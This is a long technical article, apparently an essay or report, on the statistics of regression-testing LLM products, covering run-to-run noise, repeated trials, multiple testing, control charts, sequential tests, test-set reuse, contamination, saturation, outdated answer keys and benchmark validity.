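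Storing some of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's intermediate results at lower precision reduced its score on a suite of 25,282 items by 0.79 points. The outcome changed on 9.0% of items. If the two versions were equally good, changes this lopsided would occur about once in 60,000 tries. A rule that ignored drops under 2 points would have missed this one. Another compressed version of the same model changed the outcome on 8.7% of items but had no measurable drop in score. A large number of changed outcomes is therefore a poor sign of damage unless most of the changes are for the worse.

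Kübler and colleagues also recommend removing items whose outcomes are unlikely to change. Of the 12,032 items in MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice test, 5,604 never changed outcome over ten slightly randomised runs of the original model. Without those items, the suite still detected 2,116 of the 2,472 outcome changes caused by heavy compression. The trimmed suite can show whether a model has got worse, but its pass rate no longer measures accuracy on the full test.

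Pairing helps less when the two systems are less alike. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many thousands of pairs of models and found that the variance of the difference in their scores was usually about *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. At a 70% pass rate, this means about 21% of items change outcome. A team that replaces its model with another company's should therefore expect the smallest drop it can detect on 519 items to be about 5.6 points, even with pairing. Editing a prompt may change far fewer outcomes, but the team has to count them to find out.

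### Related items and small slices

These formulas assume independent items, but benchmark writers often base several items on one document or write many variants of one question. In Miller's analysis of DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by assuming independence. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew sets of 100 school maths problems made from templates. When each problem came from a different template, the score varied between draws with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. When the set had ten problems from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points.

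The usual correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of items in a group and *ρ* is the correlation between them. If the 519 items came in groups of five and the changes within a group had a correlation of 0.2, the variance would be 1.8 times as large and the smallest detectable drop would rise from 3.9 to 5.2 points. Qiu found that results from earlier systems can predict this loss of precision quite well, so a team can allow for it before writing more variants of old items.

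The multipliers 1.96 and 0.84 can also be unreliable for slices, because they come from the normal distribution, which describes averages of many items well but not averages of a few. In simulations reported in *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found that nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 items, and less often with fewer. If a system passes all 20 items in a slice, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the system is certain to be perfect. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. For 20 passes out of 20, both run from about 84% to almost 100%, so the true failure rate could still be one in seven.

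### Variation between identical runs

Some test outcomes change from run to run even if the team changes nothing. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve configurations of coding agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with automated tests to check the solutions. Each configuration's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points in pass rate. A team that ran each version once could easily mistake such a gap for an improvement or a regression.

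The variation comes partly from the random choice of tokens. Outputs can differ even at a temperature of 0, which should remove this randomness, because servers process requests in batches. Batching can change the order in which computers add rounded numbers, which slightly changes the sums. An identical rerun of Kübler and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model changed 1.3% of outcomes, and a change of hardware or serving software changed 2.4% to 2.8%. Tools add more variation when they return different results or respond at different speeds, as do LLM judges when they score the same answer differently.

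A tiny difference between two runs of an agent can grow until one succeeds and the other fails. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiments, two runs at temperature 0 produced the same first 93 tokens on a problem in Django, a web framework. One run then planned to search for a particular class, while the other planned to check the source code. The first searched a single file and later put its new code in the wrong place. The second searched the whole directory and solved the problem.

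Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because it also changes the behaviour under test. One of the coding agents solved 31.4% of the problems at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at a temperature of 0, with a standard deviation of 1 point at both.

Scores vary between runs much more for some systems than for others. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents that make programs faster, reports standard deviations of 0.6 to 3.9 points over three rounds for eight agents. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), an agent operating a computer got the same score in all five runs on 48 of 50 tasks. A team has to measure the variation in its own product, which it can do by running an unchanged version several times.

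Those repeated runs also show where the variation arises. *AgentLens* (2026) describes five identical runs of a coding agent on 32 test cases. The agent passed an automatic check of its final result every time on 15 cases, failed it every time on one, and had mixed results on the other 16. That check accounted for 60.5% of the variance in the overall score, more than the LLM judge's ratings did. A better judge would have done little to stabilize the score, because the agent itself was unreliable on half of the cases.

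### What repeated trials buy

Wang separates prediction noise, which comes from different answers to the same item, from data noise, which comes from the choice of items. If a team runs each item *K* times and averages the results, the variance of the score becomes:

(data variance + prediction variance/*K*)/*n*

Repeats therefore reduce only prediction noise. In Miller's example with 198 items, the smallest detectable difference between two models is 13.2 points with one answer per item and 7.5 points with ten. By the formula, no number of repeats could bring it below 6.6 points.

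For the analytics agent, how much repeated runs help depends on how many outcomes change when the team reruns the old version. If 10% change, the same share as between the two versions, the variation is all prediction noise, and four runs of each version would reduce the smallest detectable drop from 3.9 to 1.9 points. If only 2% change, most of the variation comes from real differences between the versions. Four runs would then reduce the smallest detectable drop only to 3.6 points, and the team would do better to write more items.

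In Wang's comparisons, prediction noise was usually the larger of the two sources of noise once the results were paired. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison of two typical models needs a difference of about 11 points to be significant at the 5% level. Pairing the results reduces that to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated runs reduces it to between 2 and 4.

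Detecting a small change in a coding agent takes many repeated runs. Bjarnason and colleagues observed a median standard deviation of 1.5 points. At that level, a team would need nine full runs of each version to detect a 2-point change with 80% power, and 36 to detect a 1-point change. Two runs of each are enough for a 5-point change. These figures allow only for prediction noise on the suite's 500 problems, so they apply to the pass rate on those problems rather than on similar problems in general.

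### Accuracy on these items and on similar ones

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues), which NIST published in February 2026 as NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalised accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is accuracy on the fixed set of items, and generalised accuracy is accuracy on all potential items of the same kind. Prediction noise makes estimates of both uncertain, but data noise affects only estimates of generalised accuracy, so their confidence intervals are wider.

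A regression test can track either benchmark accuracy or generalised accuracy. If each of the 519 items is a task that the product must perform, a drop in benchmark accuracy matters in itself, and enough repeats can reveal even a very small drop. If the items stand for thousands of similar questions, the team needs generalised accuracy, and a drop on these 519 items might not recur on another 519. The 8- and 4-point figures above are for generalised accuracy.

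Keller and colleagues recommend estimating it with a generalised linear mixed model. For items that a system passes or fails, such a model usually works as follows:

1. Collect the outcome of every trial, labelled with the system and the item.
2. Express the log-odds of a pass as the system's ability minus the item's difficulty.
3. Treat the difficulties as random draws from a bell-shaped distribution, and estimate its spread together with the abilities.
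4. Average each system's predicted pass rate over that distribution to get its generalised accuracy and a confidence interval.

The method is called "mixed" because it treats the systems' abilities as fixed and the items' difficulties as random. It is more precise than a simple average, which treats each system separately, because it uses all the systems' results to learn about each item.

The team tested the approach on simulated data and on 22 leading language models with three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in many languages). According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, the mixed model gave about the same estimates of generalised accuracy as simpler methods, but with narrower confidence intervals. Some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised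 accuracy. The usual standard error formula made the intervals for benchmark accuracy wider than necessary because it includes data noise that is irrelevant to that measure.

A mixed-effects model can also show whether a team needs more questions or more repeats of each one. A group of language models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about simple tables and one about logical fallacies. The models answered each table question fairly consistently, but some of those questions were much harder than others. The fallacy questions were closer in difficulty, and the answers to each one were less consistent. Repeats would therefore help more with the fallacy task, and extra questions more with the table task.

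The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, for example about how item difficulty is distributed, which evaluators can partly check against the data. Generalised accuracy also covers only items like those in the benchmark, not everything users ask.

### False alarms from frequent checks

In 30 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. A team that runs its benchmark 11 times a day makes 30 checks in under three days. The checks are rarely independent, because the team compares many new runs with one old baseline. If the baseline run scored high by chance, every later version looks slightly worse. Averaging the baseline over several runs helps.

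Large suites produce false alarms within a single run. HELM measured 98 pairs of scenario and metric. If a team tested each pair for a change at the 5% level, it should expect about five false alarms (98 × 0.05) per run when nothing has changed. That average holds even if the metrics are correlated, although the alarms would then tend to cluster. An engineer who has to investigate five false alarms after every run will probably start to ignore them.

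The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each of the 98 pairs would then be tested at the 0.05% level, and the chance of any false alarm in a run would be at most 5%. However, the tests would be less sensitive. For a scenario with 519 items, 10% of which change outcome, the smallest detectable drop would rise from about 4 points to about 6.

A team can also make fewer tests. Kübler and colleagues propose three ways to combine several tasks into one decision:

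- The pooled test counts all the negative flips and repairs as if they came from one large task. It works best when many tasks get slightly worse.
- The maximum-drop test takes the task with the strongest sign of a drop and uses simulation to find how strong the strongest sign would be by chance. It works best when only one task is affected.
- Fisher's method adds up the evidence from the separate tasks and falls between the other two.

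A product team that cares about a few slices could run one pooled test and, on each of those slices, a test corrected for multiple comparisons. It should choose the slices before it sees the results, since choosing the worst-looking slice afterwards amounts to testing all of them.

### Control charts

Corrections for multiple testing suit a known number of tests, but a team that re-runs its suite every few hours keeps adding tests indefinitely. Factories have long had the same problem when monitoring production lines, and they use control charts to handle it. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes three kinds of control chart that also suit deployed AI systems.

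A Shewhart chart compares each new score with fixed limits. Suppose repeated runs of an unchanged system have an average pass rate of 70% with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the team sets an alarm at 67%, three standard deviations below the average. A false alarm would occur about once in 740 runs, or every 67 days at 11 runs a day. If the true pass rate fell by 1 point and stayed there, each run would have a 2.3% chance of triggering the alarm, so detection would take 44 runs on average.

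A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart detects small, lasting drops sooner because it adds up evidence from successive runs:

1. Start a running total at zero.
2. After each run, add the shortfall from 70%, minus an allowance of half a point.
3. If the total is negative, set it back to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when it exceeds a limit, such as 5 points.

While nothing is wrong, the allowance keeps bringing the total back to zero. After a lasting drop of 1 point, the total grows by about half a point per run and reaches the limit after roughly ten runs, or one day. With these settings, a false alarm would occur about once in 900 runs. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) explains that statisticians choose the limit by this average time between false alarms. The third kind of chart tracks an exponentially weighted moving average, in which each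 new score counts for a fixed fraction and older scores count for less and less. This chart also detects small shifts well.

Control charts need a good estimate of normal variation, which requires a fair number of runs of an unchanged system. They work best for scheduled runs meant to detect unannounced changes by a provider. After a deliberate change that alters the score, the team has to establish a new baseline.

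### Tests that stay valid at any stopping time

An ordinary significance test is valid only if the team fixes the amount of data in advance. If someone checks the result after every new item and stops as soon as it appears significant, the chance of a false alarm keeps growing. Li (2026) measured this effect in *Who Drifted*, using simulations where an LLM judge repeatedly scored a fixed set of answers. Li applied an ordinary test at the 5% level after each new score. Even when the judge had not changed, this procedure raised a false alarm in 75% of simulations on one dataset and 67% on another.

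Sequential tests based on e-values avoid this problem. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes how they control false alarms even when evaluators choose what to test, and when to stop, as they go along. The idea resembles a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. For a comparison of two versions, a simple form works like this:

1. Start with 1 unit of imaginary money.
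2. Whenever an item changes outcome, bet 40% of the money that it is a negative flip. Multiply the money by 1.4 if it is, and by 0.6 if it is a repair.
3. Raise an alarm if the money ever reaches 20 units.

If the versions are equally good, the two multipliers are equally likely and average 1, so the game is fair. In a fair game that starts with 1 unit and can't go into debt, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. This is Ville's inequality, and it limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% however often the team checks the results and whenever it stops.

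With 36 negative flips and 16 repairs, the money would end at about 51 units, well above the alarm level. With 34 and 18, it would end at about 9, below the alarm level, although the result would be significant in an ordinary two-sided paired test run once at the end. Being able to check the results at any time therefore reduces sensitivity somewhat, and a team that needs only one decision after a full run is better off with the ordinary test.

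In Li's simulations, a test of this kind raised false alarms about 3% of the time. On the first dataset, it detected a real change of judge model in 97% of simulations, compared with 8% for a CUSUM-type chart calibrated to a similar rate of false alarms. On the second, the figures were 83% and 40%. Li designed the test, and two datasets are too few to tell how large its advantage would be elsewhere. But the flaw in repeated ordinary tests follows from the mathematics, so it would affect any team that keeps checking a dashboard.

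The same mathematics gives confidence sequences, confidence intervals that remain valid after every item. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses them to end an evaluation as soon as the estimate is accurate enough. A team could stop a three-hour run early when a new version is clearly broken and run the full suite only on versions whose results are close.

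## Does a test wear out when it is run again and again?

The statistical tests described so far assume that the test items did not influence how developers built the new version. That is rarely true of a suite that runs several times a day, because developers use the results to decide what to change next. This can make a suite's scores less informative, as can three other problems. The table shows which of these four problems affect public suites, which anyone can download, and which affect private suites kept within a company.

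| Cause | Public suite | Private suite | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers tune the system to the test | Yes | Yes, if they see the results | Scores rise more than quality on similar items |
| Contamination | Yes | Only if the items leak | Memorised answers look like ability |
| Saturation | Yes | Yes | Further improvements hardly show |
| Answers go out of date | Yes | Yes, unless someone updates them | Correct answers count as mistakes |

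Only tuning depends directly on how often a team uses the suite. The other three would occur even if the team ran it once a year.

### How reuse can mislead

Suppose a team has *k* versions of a system, all chosen before anyone sees the test, and scores each on the same *n* items. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, says that the chance of one score being wrong by more than *ε* is at most 2e^(−2*ε*²*n*). The chance that any of the *k* scores is that wrong is at most *k* times as large. Setting this limit to 5% gives the margin of error:

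*ε* = √(ln(40*k*)/(2*n*))

For the analytics agent's 519 items, the margin is 6.0 points for one version and 9.8 points for 574 versions. (The 6.0 is larger than the 4 points given earlier because Hoeffding's inequality holds for any pass rate.) The margin grows only as √(log *k*/*n*), so a team can test very many versions if the results don't influence which versions it builds.

If they do, the worst case is much worse. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, note that a simple strategy can then bias a score by as much as √(*k*/*n*). Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe such a strategy for a contest with hidden yes-or-no answers:

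1. Submit *k* sets of random answers and see their scores.
2. Keep the sets that score at least 50%.
3. For each question, choose the answer that most of the kept sets gave.

Each kept set matches slightly more than half of the hidden answers by luck. Its advantage over half is typically proportional to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of questions. If there are *k* random sets, a majority vote over the roughly *k*/2 that are kept multiplies this advantage by an amount proportional to √*k*. With 519 questions and 574 random sets, the vote would score about 72% on the test and 50% on new questions.

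Once *k* exceeds *n*, √(*k*/*n*) is greater than 1 and the bound gives no information, because a score can't be wrong by more than 100 points. This would happen after about 47 days if every run of the analytics agent's benchmark tested a new version.

An analyst can also overfit without meaning to. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, using 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. The simulated analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on the held-out examples, although no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%.

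### Limiting what developers learn

Dwork and colleagues proposed a reusable holdout, which lets developers check their work against hidden items while learning very little about them. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, works as follows:

1. Score the new version on items that the developers can see and on the hidden items.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points plus some random noise, report only the score on the visible items.
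3. If they differ by more, report the hidden score with noise added, and deduct one unit from a fixed budget.
4. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

As long as their changes work equally well on both sets, developers learn only that the scores are close. The number of checks can therefore grow exponentially with the number of hidden items, provided few checks reveal overfitting. In the simulation with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% score. The proof requires far more cautious settings than the simulation used, and Dwork and colleagues say they didn't intend the proof's settings for direct use.

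Blum and Hardt's Ladder, designed for competition leaderboards, reports a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. Lucky results quickly become useless to an attacker, because each one raises the score the next must beat. With *k* submissions and *n* test examples, the error in the best score is at most on the order of (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3), so it grows very slowly with the number of submissions. When Blum and Hardt applied a version of the Ladder to 1,785 submissions from a real contest, the rankings hardly changed.

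The Ladder is a poor fit for regression testing because it hides every drop in quality. It may also be unsafe for small suites, since *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness in the Ladder that leads to severe overfitting when the test set is small.

Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, designed a release gate for models that change often. One team supplies the test items, and another submits new versions and learns only whether each one passed. The software calculates how many items are needed, counts the tests, and signals when new items are needed because the old ones have been used for the allotted number of tests. The developers can then use the old items.

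The calculation rests on how little a pass or a fail can tell the developers. If they see nothing else, each new version can depend only on the starting point and the sequence of earlier results. A series of *H* tests has 2^*H* possible sequences, so it is enough to make the test reliable for every version that any of them could produce. For a margin of error *ε* and a chance *δ* of a wrong decision, the number of items is:

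*n* = (*H* ln 2 + ln(1/*δ*))/(2*ε*²)

Renggli and colleagues describe a gate that requires accuracy above 80%, with a margin of 5 points, 32 tests and a 0.01% chance of error. It needs (22.18 + 9.21)/0.005, or 6,279 items. If the developers never learned the results, 2,536 would be enough. By the same reasoning, showing them the exact score each time would require over 70,000 items, because a score on *n* items can have *n* + 1 values, while a pass-or-fail result has only two. With a margin of 1 point, even the pass-or-fail gate needs about 157,000 items.

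Renggli and colleagues found that many of their users could provide 30,000 to 60,000 labels for every 32 tests, at two seconds per label. Writing a question for an analytics agent takes much longer. With 519 items, a 10-point margin and a 5% chance of error, the formula allows ten tests, less than a day's use at 11 runs a day. The formula also holds only if developers never see the failed items, but many teams read failures to work out what to fix.

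Some of their refinements are more practical. If a new version changes at most 10% of a model's predictions, about 67,000 items are enough for 32 tests with feedback, accurate to within 1 point. That is roughly a tenth of what the basic method needs for such a comparison. For each new version, the team needs to label only the items on which the two versions differ. The team can also tell developers when a version fails, without needing more items, if it replaces the whole test after the first pass, because the developers' history then contains only failures.

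### Overfitting in practice

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked whether almost a decade of intensive use had spoiled two image classification benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. They built a new test set for each, following the original procedures for collecting and labelling images as closely as they could. Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet test and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test.

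The pattern across models suggests that overfitting did not cause those drops. If years of tuning had inflated the scores, the newest models should have lost the most. Instead, the rankings stayed almost the same, and each additional point on the old CIFAR-10 test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a much older method fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest candidate images, the models almost exactly matched their original ImageNet scores.

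*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 competitions on Kaggle, a platform for machine learning contests. Kaggle shows participants their scores on one part of the test set during a contest and uses another part for the final ranking. A large gap between the two scores would suggest overfitting. Roelofs and colleagues found little sign of it, and even among the highest-scoring submissions the effect was typically less than 1 percentage point of accuracy.

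Real developers seem to stay far from the worst case partly because they don't combine random guesses. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who only check whether they have clearly beaten their previous best are in effect using the Ladder. Mania and colleagues point to the similarity between models. Among the 66 ImageNet models they compared, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. When models are similar, an outlier is less likely to occur by chance. Another possible reason is that overfitting is harder when each item has many possible labels, as *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) argues.

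Versions of one product are probably even more alike than competing image models, so a team that picks the best of several prompts should see less inflation from luck. Suppose it tries 20 equally good prompts on the 519 items, and any two of them differ in outcome on 10% of items. The best score would exceed the average by about 1.8 points through luck alone. With unrelated outcomes and a 70% pass rate, the gap would be almost 4 points, but even 1.8 points is enough to make a useless edit look like an improvement.

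In other ways, the evidence from images and Kaggle is less reassuring for such a team. The ImageNet test has 50,000 images, and the four largest Kaggle contests scored by accuracy each had more than 3,000 items in the visible part of the test. Two of the exceptions that Roelofs and colleagues found look more like a company's private suite. One had only 90 visible items, and the other had about 4,000 items from seven people.

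Kaggle also hides the correct answers, while a product team can read every failed item and add a sentence to the prompt to fix it. Similar requests should improve too if the sentence states a general rule, but only the test score improves if it amounts to the answer to one question. Automatic prompt search can also raise the test score without improving similar requests, and nobody may notice.

The nearest comparison is the automatic search for good settings in conventional machine learning. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found at least some overfitting caused by this search, or "overtuning", in about 40% of runs, and neural networks were more prone to it than most other methods. It therefore seems reasonable to expect modest overfitting from ordinary prompt editing, and more when engineers fix individual items in a small suite. A team can measure it by hiding some items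 from developers and checking whether gains on the visible items also appear on the hidden ones.

### Training on the test

Contamination can inflate scores far more than tuning usually does. Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025) deliberately produced an extreme case in *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*. They trained small, old language models, each with fewer than 250 million parameters, on the public test items of HELM-lite, a version of HELM with ten scenarios. In one experiment, they trained each model on nine scenarios and tested it on all ten.

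The table compares one of these models, a version of BART with 69 million parameters, with the leaders on the HELM-lite leaderboard on 1 May 2025. The model was not trained on OpenBookQA.

| Scenario | Leading model | Leader's score | BART's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.9% | 88.5% |
| MedQA (medicine) | GPT-4o | 86.3% | 86.5% |
| LegalBench (law) | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 75.7% | 99.5% |
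| NarrativeQA (stories) | GPT-4o | 80.4% | 97.8% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.6% | 98.0% |
| MATH (harder maths) | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| WMT 2014 (translation) | Palmyra X V3 | 26.2% | 73.8% |
| Natural Questions, with passage | Amazon Nova Pro | 82.9% | 99.4% |
| Natural Questions, without passage | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 99.8% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.2% | 0.0% |

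BART beat the leader on all nine scenarios it had seen in training. Its score of zero on OpenBookQA suggests that it wasn't choosing among the four options, since random guessing would score about 25%. When Hasan and colleagues trained the same model on MMLU alone, it scored 89.7% there and under 3% on each of the other nine scenarios.

The experiment shows that a high HELM-lite score doesn't prove ability, but it can't be used to estimate how much contamination inflates the scores of ordinary models. Hasan and colleagues trained models on the test items for up to 100 passes, whereas a commercial model's training data might contain an item a few times among vast amounts of other text. They describe their set-up as a worst case and did not test larger models.

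Evidence about ordinary models is harder to interpret. *Static Benchmarks Are Broken* argues that fixed tests reward memorisation, citing sharp drops in MMLU and GSM8K scores when someone reorders the answers, rephrases the questions or adds irrelevant details. Memorisation could cause these drops, but so could a general sensitivity to wording and format, of the kind OPT showed in HELM.

The effect of contamination on a regression test depends on what the team has changed. If the team edits a prompt and keeps the model, both versions have the same memorised answers, so the comparison remains fair but becomes less sensitive. If a fifth of the items pass from memory whatever the prompt, a 5-point drop on the rest appears as a 4-point drop overall. Replacing the model is riskier, because a newer model may have seen more of a public suite, which could raise its score and hide a real loss of quality.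 A private suite can have the same problem if, for example, engineers fine-tune a model on logs that include earlier test runs.

### Saturation

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29 of them. They calculated saturation as e^(−*R*²), where *R* is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. This is near 1 when the top models' scores are too close to separate and near 0 when they are far apart. Values of 0.7 or more count as high.

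The figure of 29 depends heavily on one choice. Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number of items in the standard error formula, instead of the number itself, to stop very large benchmarks from dominating the results. A benchmark with 10,000 items and top scores from 90% down to 88% would get a value of about 0.8, although that gap is more than four standard errors by the usual formula. When they used the full number, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation changed much less, so comparisons between groups are more trustworthy than the total.

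High saturation was somewhat more common among older benchmarks, at 54.5% of those older than 60 months compared with 42.9% of those released in the past 24 months, but the trend was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with more items were less saturated. Keeping the test private made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a benefit.

Scores can also stop rising well below 100% because of faults in the test. Akhtar and colleagues cite a report by OpenAI that, of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed, many had tests that rejected correct solutions. When a score levels off, an engineer has to read the remaining failures to learn whether the system or the suite is at fault.

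A saturated suite can't help a team choose between two excellent models, but it can still reveal regressions. If an unchanged product consistently passes all 519 items and a new version fails five, the probability of such a result by chance is 1 in 32 under a one-sided paired test, so a drop of about 1 point would be significant. The suite can't show improvements, and it may miss damage to harder tasks. Kübler and colleagues' results on MMLU-Pro suggest that items a system passes easily are often insensitive to small changes.

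### Answers that go out of date

A correct answer key can become wrong when the facts change. SelfAware, a benchmark released in 2023, gives China as the most populous country, but the correct answer is now India. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, looked for such errors in five popular tests of factual knowledge. They used a language model to find items whose answers could change over time, searched Wikipedia and the web for the current answers, and compared these with the answer keys as of July 2025.

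| Benchmark | Released | Time-sensitive items with outdated answers | Time-sensitive items on which GPT-4o mini was right but marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | July 2017 | 37.1% | 19.9% |
| BoolQ | May 2019 | 63.8% | 17.1% |
| Natural Questions | July 2019 | 24.2% | 24.1% |
| TruthfulQA | May 2022 | 36.9% | 23.1% |
| SelfAware | July 2023 | 28.3% | 22.1% |

These are shares of the time-sensitive items, so the effect on a whole benchmark is smaller. They are also approximate, because human reviewers judged that the search had found the right answer only about 90% of the time. The type of question probably matters more than the benchmark's age, since Natural Questions is four years older than SelfAware but has a lower share of outdated answers.

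The models' answers also depended on the text in the prompt. BoolQ supplies a passage with each question, and some of these passages are out of date. Without the passage, Qwen2.5-7B's answers matched the current facts 2.7 percentage points more often than they matched the answer key, but with the passage, they matched the answer key 12.2 points more often.

Outdated reference answers can cause a product that retrieves documents to score lower on a regression test after it improves. Suppose 10% of the 519 items are time-sensitive and a third of those have outdated reference answers. If the team updates the product's documents and the product starts to answer all of those items correctly, its score could fall by more than 3 points. A release gate might then block the update, while a product that still used last year's documents would pass.

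## Do scores on a general suite predict how a deployed product behaves?

A suite can have fresh items and a correct answer key and still measure something that matters little to a product's users. Validity is the degree to which a score supports the conclusion drawn from it. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) sets out one account of the concept, in which validity belongs to a particular interpretation or use of a score, not to the test itself. Scores on school maths problems, for example, can be good evidence of which model is better at school maths but very poor evidence of which would serve a bank's customers better.

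The idea comes from psychological testing. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, list several kinds of validity, four of which matter most to a product team:

- Content validity means that the items cover every important part of the job.
- Ecological validity means that the test conditions resemble real ones, including the product's own prompt and tools.
- Predictive validity means that systems with higher scores later do better in use.
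- Discriminant validity means that the score tracks the quality in question and not something else, such as the general strength of the model.

A team can judge content and ecological validity by comparing a benchmark's items with its users' requests, but judging predictive validity requires results from real use, which benchmark designers rarely collect. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Of the papers, 53.4% offered some evidence of validity, 31.2% included a comparison with a more realistic setting, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites a review of 84 papers, of which 83% measured technical performance but only 30% included human-centred evaluation.

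*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, collects a wider set of objections from about 110 publications that criticise benchmarks, dated 2014 to 2024. The objections include biased data, poor documentation, contamination and a failure to separate real differences from noise. Most benchmarks evaluate text, and evaluate it once, while AI systems increasingly handle images and sound and interact with people and other software. Benchmarks also can't cover problems that nobody has thought of. Developers have commercial reasons to pursue high scores, and some game the tests.

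Because Eriksson and colleagues selected papers that criticize benchmarks, their review can't show how often benchmarks work well. Running a suite after every change answers the objection about testing only once, but any mismatch between the test items and real use recurs in every run.

### Comparing models and comparing changes

*Gold vs. Translation* (2026) points out that any two benchmarks will correlate simply because strong models do well at most things. This makes a general suite useful as a first filter, since a team choosing among 30 models can probably drop the lowest scorers without testing them in its product.

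For the same reason, a high correlation is weak evidence that a test measures a particular skill. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), tests of mathematical reasoning should correlate with each other, but the pattern of correlations should also distinguish them from tests of other abilities. Even a test on the right subject can fail to predict how a product performs in use. *Gold vs. Translation* cites evidence that high scores on medical exam benchmarks such as MedQA, one of the HELM-lite scenarios, don't predict performance on real clinical records.

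A team that already has a product usually needs to know whether a change will help its users. The standard way to find out is an A/B test, in which a company gives the new version to a random group of users and compares their results with those of users who still have the old one. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, asks when a team could skip this step and rely on offline tests, meaning tests without real users. The paper, from the music streaming company Spotify, separates four kinds of evidence:

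| What is compared | Across | What agreement would support |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic grades and human grades | Individual answers | Trusting the grader |
| Benchmark scores and human preferences | Models | Choosing a model |
| A score and an outcome for the same user | Users in one experiment | Explaining how one change affected users |
| Change in score and change in outcome | Past changes to a product | Releasing a similar change without an A/B test |

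Evidence that suite scores predict product behavior for one kind of change doesn't show that they do for another. Two models 20 points apart on a suite probably differ in many abilities that users notice. But a 2-point gain from a prompt edit may come from longer answers, which could earn higher grades while annoying users. The only way to learn whether such gains carry over to the product is to compare offline and A/B results for past changes of the same type.

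Measurement noise makes the relationship look weaker than it is. In Schultzberg's worked example, the true effects of past changes on the test explain 60% of the variance in their true effects on users. But only 80% of the variance in the measured test effects and 50% of the variance in the measured user effects is real, and the rest is noise. The test effects would therefore appear to explain only 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 24%, of the variance in user effects. If the team knows how noisy each measurement was, it can use a statistical correction to recover the 60%.

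Even with a relationship that strong, the team can decide on few changes from the test score alone. If it accepts at most a 10% risk that a released change fails to help users, it can release changes that raise the score by at least 2.94 points and reject those that lower it by at least 3.02. The first group makes up 14% of changes and the second 6%, so the other 80% still need an A/B test. These figures assume that the effects follow a bell-shaped distribution and that the next change resembles past ones.

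A biased grader can reverse the result. Suppose a change raises an agent's true success rate from 63% to 65%. The grader correctly rejects 95% of bad answers from both versions, but accepts 90% of the old version's good answers and only 87% of the new version's. The measured success rate falls from 58.55% to 58.3%, and adding more items would only make the team more confident in the wrong conclusion.

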